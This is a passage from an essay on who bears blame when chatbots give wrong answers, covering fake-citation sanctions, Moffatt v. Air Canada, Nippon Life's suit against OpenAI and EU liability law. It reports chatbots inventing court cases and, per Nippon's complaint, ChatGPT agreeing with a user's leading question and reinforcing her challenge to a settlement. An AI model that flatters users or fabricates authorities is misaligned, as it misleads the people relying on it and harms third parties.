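The person nearest to an accident tends to get blamed regardless of these arguments. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the technology's reputation.

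One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps and made the accident much worse. But they needed to know the water level, and the control room had no direct indicator of it. The reading they relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control.

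The concept fits a chatbot's user only in part, because the accountant had complete control over the jars but lacked knowledge. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a closer match. Elish uses it to show the limits of her idea. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The accountant couldn't see the error either, but the accountant's screen showed a general warning, which makes it easy to say afterward that the user should have checked.

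Elish writes about public blame, mostly in the United States, and does not try to calculate how much legal responsibility anyone should bear. But she suggests that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. The climbers on Mount Shasta, for instance, said publicly that they had relied too much on AI.

Excusing users may, however, weaken their reason to check. If somebody else always pays the $10,000 in the citation example, looking up a case saves the user nothing. But a user who bears 40% of the loss saves $190 on average by making a $10 check, and even a 3% share would make the check worthwhile. This assumes that users know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong, but many don't.

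The objection is most convincing for people who could check but don't bother. Money and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but they could work out the puzzles for themselves. The accountant had an excellent reason to avoid poisoning the household, and it made no difference. Developers also have less reason to prevent errors if users always bear the consequences.

### Sanctions for invented citations

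When a court filing contains an invented case, judges usually hold the person who signed it responsible. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers and people who represent themselves certify, when they file a document, that they have made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" into the facts and the law. The duty is the same for both, but a judge can expect more inquiry from someone with legal training.

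Supervisors can share the penalty. According to Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig*, a Swedish news report, a federal judge in San Francisco fined a leading partner at a law firm in May 2026 after a subordinate filed invented citations. The judge also reprimanded the partner and ordered training in the ethical use of AI. A Swedish court questioned the hourly fee of a lawyer who had cited Supreme Court judgments that didn't exist.

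Judges have treated people without lawyers both harshly and leniently for citing fake cases. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court ordered a man who represented himself to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's legal costs. Only two of the 24 cases in his brief were genuine. He said he had hired an online consultant and hadn't known that the consultant would use AI. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British tax tribunal accepted that a woman who cited nine invented decisions had not known they were false or how to check them, and it did not penalize her for citing them.

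Both people pleaded ignorance, but only one paid. The courts had different powers, and the Missouri brief also broke other rules, so these two cases can't show how judges generally treat people without lawyers. A fair comparison would need many filings with similar errors. Comparing fines also misses some of the consequences, because a lawyer can lose clients or a license for citing an invented case.

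### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Companies have less success blaming the user when the chatbot is part of their own service. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

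Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

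The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have discovered the mistake by following the link. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, or why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. It awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, with no deduction for not opening the link. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

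Hedley (2024), in a note to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls this a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A better-prepared company might do better, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The facts were also unusually favorable to the customer because Air Canada is the highest authority on its own refund policy, whereas a developer whose chatbot gives canning advice can at least say that it never claimed to set the boiling times.

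### Suits against developers

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over advice that ChatGPT had given Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against Nippon and signed away any future claims. The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) summarizes the complaint. A year after the settlement, Dela Torre was unhappy with it, and her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". According to the complaint, ChatGPT's answer was yes.

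She dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The judge refused, but she had already started a second lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped with at least 44 filings, one of which cited a nonexistent case, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, puts the alleged total at more than 60. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

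If the complaint is accurate, a user asked ChatGPT a leading question, ChatGPT agreed, and she acted on its answer. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes Nippon's allegation that ChatGPT's help "encouraged and reinforced" her desire to challenge the settlement, which would be amplification. But she was dissatisfied before she opened the chat, and Nippon has an interest in making ChatGPT's part look large.

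OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words and not a "person". OpenAI also said a tool can't have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require, including the claim that OpenAI wrongly interfered with the settlement. Nippon answered that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool and showed intent in how it trained the model. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them.

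OpenAI's argument about intent may well be right, but it wouldn't help the company much in other cases. A claim that a company was careless or sold a defective product doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm, so the accountant wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to spoil the beans.

Nippon also claims that OpenAI practiced law without a license. Kalish thinks this would be an easy case if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same advice. He also notes that Illinois has a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI better than the older statute Nippon relied on. The case was still pending when he wrote on October 9, 2026.

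Nippon had no chance to check ChatGPT's answers, so Dela Torre's carelessness is no reason to leave the insurer with its costs. Her carelessness matters only in deciding whether she or OpenAI should pay them. In other cases, the Person suing is the user who was injured. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. In a case like his, the court may have to consider whether it was unreasonable to wait.

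### What developers promise and what they disclaim

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, under which users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. Yet it described ChatGPT to the same court as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". Kalish accuses the company of trying to benefit from two incompatible positions.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a tool can help someone prepare a case without replacing a lawyer. But people who gain access to justice through ChatGPT often can't afford a lawyer, and under the terms they aren't supposed to use it as a substitute for one.

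The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance’s U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) adds that in October 2025 OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice and for drafting court documents. The judge had refused to reopen Dela Torre's case about eight months earlier. Such a ban prevents harm only if the chatbot refuses these requests. If it still drafts motions for anyone who asks, the ban mostly helps the company blame the user.

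Other companies have made ambitious claims while keeping their terms cautious. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Tesla's Autosteer was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", though Musk also insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear any losses caused by its AI agent, which acts on their behalf.

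New York legislators have considered a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The bill directly addresses claims of competence, but a chatbot can give confident legal advice without claiming to be a lawyer.

### Product liability in the European Union

European law will soon limit how far disclaimers can protect companies from liability. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use online. Its manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. A company that sells another developer's system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. No contract can exclude this liability, and a warning alone does not make a defective product safe.

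An injured user would still face several obstacles, the first being that information does not count as a product. The rules don't cover the contents of an e-book, for example. A chatbot is software, but the recipe it writes looks a lot like information. The accountant may have a claim if a court treats the 45-minute figure as a software malfunction, but probably has none under these rules if the court treats it like a misprint in a cookbook.

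The user must then show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive takes foreseeable misuse into account, including lapses of concentration, so developers should find it harder to argue that overreliance is entirely the user's responsibility. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can accept evidence that one was likely. But a better answer from a rival chatbot does not by itself prove a defect.

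The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare or Nippon's legal costs.

A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own negligence contributed to the harm. Someone else's negligence doesn't reduce it. Suppose the accountant and a dinner guest each suffer €50,000 of harm from the beans, and a court finds the chatbot defective and the accountant 40% at fault. The accountant would receive €30,000 and the guest the full €50,000. This seems fair because the guest had no part in the conversation. Courts will have to decide whether ignoring a general warning is negligent when nothing about the answer looks wrong.

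These rules apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). An older chatbot is covered only if its developer substantially modifies it after that date. EU countries must also pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and progress has been uneven. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany was well ahead of Spain in October. Ireland had not published a draft law by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

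EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That's a fair answer to companies that want an exemption because their product is new. The comparison is weaker on shared fault, because a user's beliefs can affect a chatbot's answer but not a charger's defect.

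### A duty to guard against automation bias

Product liability applies after harm has occurred, while the EU AI Act is meant to prevent some of that harm. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can overrule the output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Awareness may not be enough. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers criticize Article 14 for requiring human oversight without examining how AI affects the overseer's judgment. In their earlier study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worrying ten intensive-care cases were. Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions,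 they did 96% to 120% worse than without AI, and they did not reliably recognize which predictions were wrong. An overseer who can't tell when the system is wrong could easily become a moral crumple zone.

Article 14 would not have helped the accountant in any case. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that the Act treats chatbots as limited-risk systems, whose providers mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education and essential services, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Even for these, the EU has postponed the duties until December 2, 2027, for standalone software and August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products.

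Italy has gone further on its own. Since September 30, 2026, people harmed by an AI system there can seek evidence from the other side and sue its insurer directly. Courts can also presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. This presumption could help users whose chat logs are incomplete, though it doesn't determine how much of the blame is theirs.

### One invented citation, filed twice

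Suppose a chatbot invents a case that supports a tenant's claim against a landlord. In one version the tenant's lawyer cites it in a court filing without looking it up, and in the other the tenant has no lawyer and files the document alone. Either way, the landlord's lawyer spends $3,000 showing that the case doesn't exist.

| Ground | A lawyer files it | The tenant files it alone |
|---|---|---|
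| Who caused the harm | The developer and the lawyer | The developer and the tenant |
| Who could foresee it | The developer, and a lawyer who has any excuse to follow legal news | The developer, and perhaps the tenant |
| Who could prevent it most cheaply | The developer or the lawyer | The developer, unless the tenant knows where to look cases up |
| Who profits | The developer and the lawyer | The developer, while the tenant saves a fee |
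| Who claimed competence | The lawyer | The developer, if it promoted the chatbot for legal work |

A lawyer who relies on a false case from an AI system should bear a large share of the blame. The lawyer was paid to know the law, holds a license that certifies this knowledge to clients and judges, and could have found the error in minutes. The law firm should share the blame if nobody supervised the work. The developer's system still produced the false case, but the developer could reasonably expect a professional to look it up.

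When the tenant files alone, the error has the same causes, but the tenant doesn't claim legal competence as a lawyer does and would find the error harder to prevent. Much of the lawyer's share of responsibility should therefore move to the developer, especially if it promoted the chatbot to people without lawyers. The tenant should keep some responsibility for putting the case before a judge, since they could have asked a librarian or court clerk how to find it. The tenant's share should be smaller still if the chatbot misdescribed a real case instead of inventing one, because that is harder for a layperson to catch.

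A judge dealing with the filing can't easily divide responsibility this way, because the developer isn't a party to the case. The judge can order the lawyer to pay the $3,000. If the judge excuses the tenant, the landlord pays it, despite having done nothing wrong. The landlord would then have to sue the developer separately to recover any of it, as Nippon is trying to do.

The tenant's share of the responsibility also depends on what other people have told them. Dela Torre had no legal training, but her own lawyer had explained that the release she signed prevented her from reopening the case. She could see that a qualified person disagreed with ChatGPT's legal arguments without knowing how to check them herself. If Nippon's account is right, she bears a larger share than a tenant who had no one to ask.
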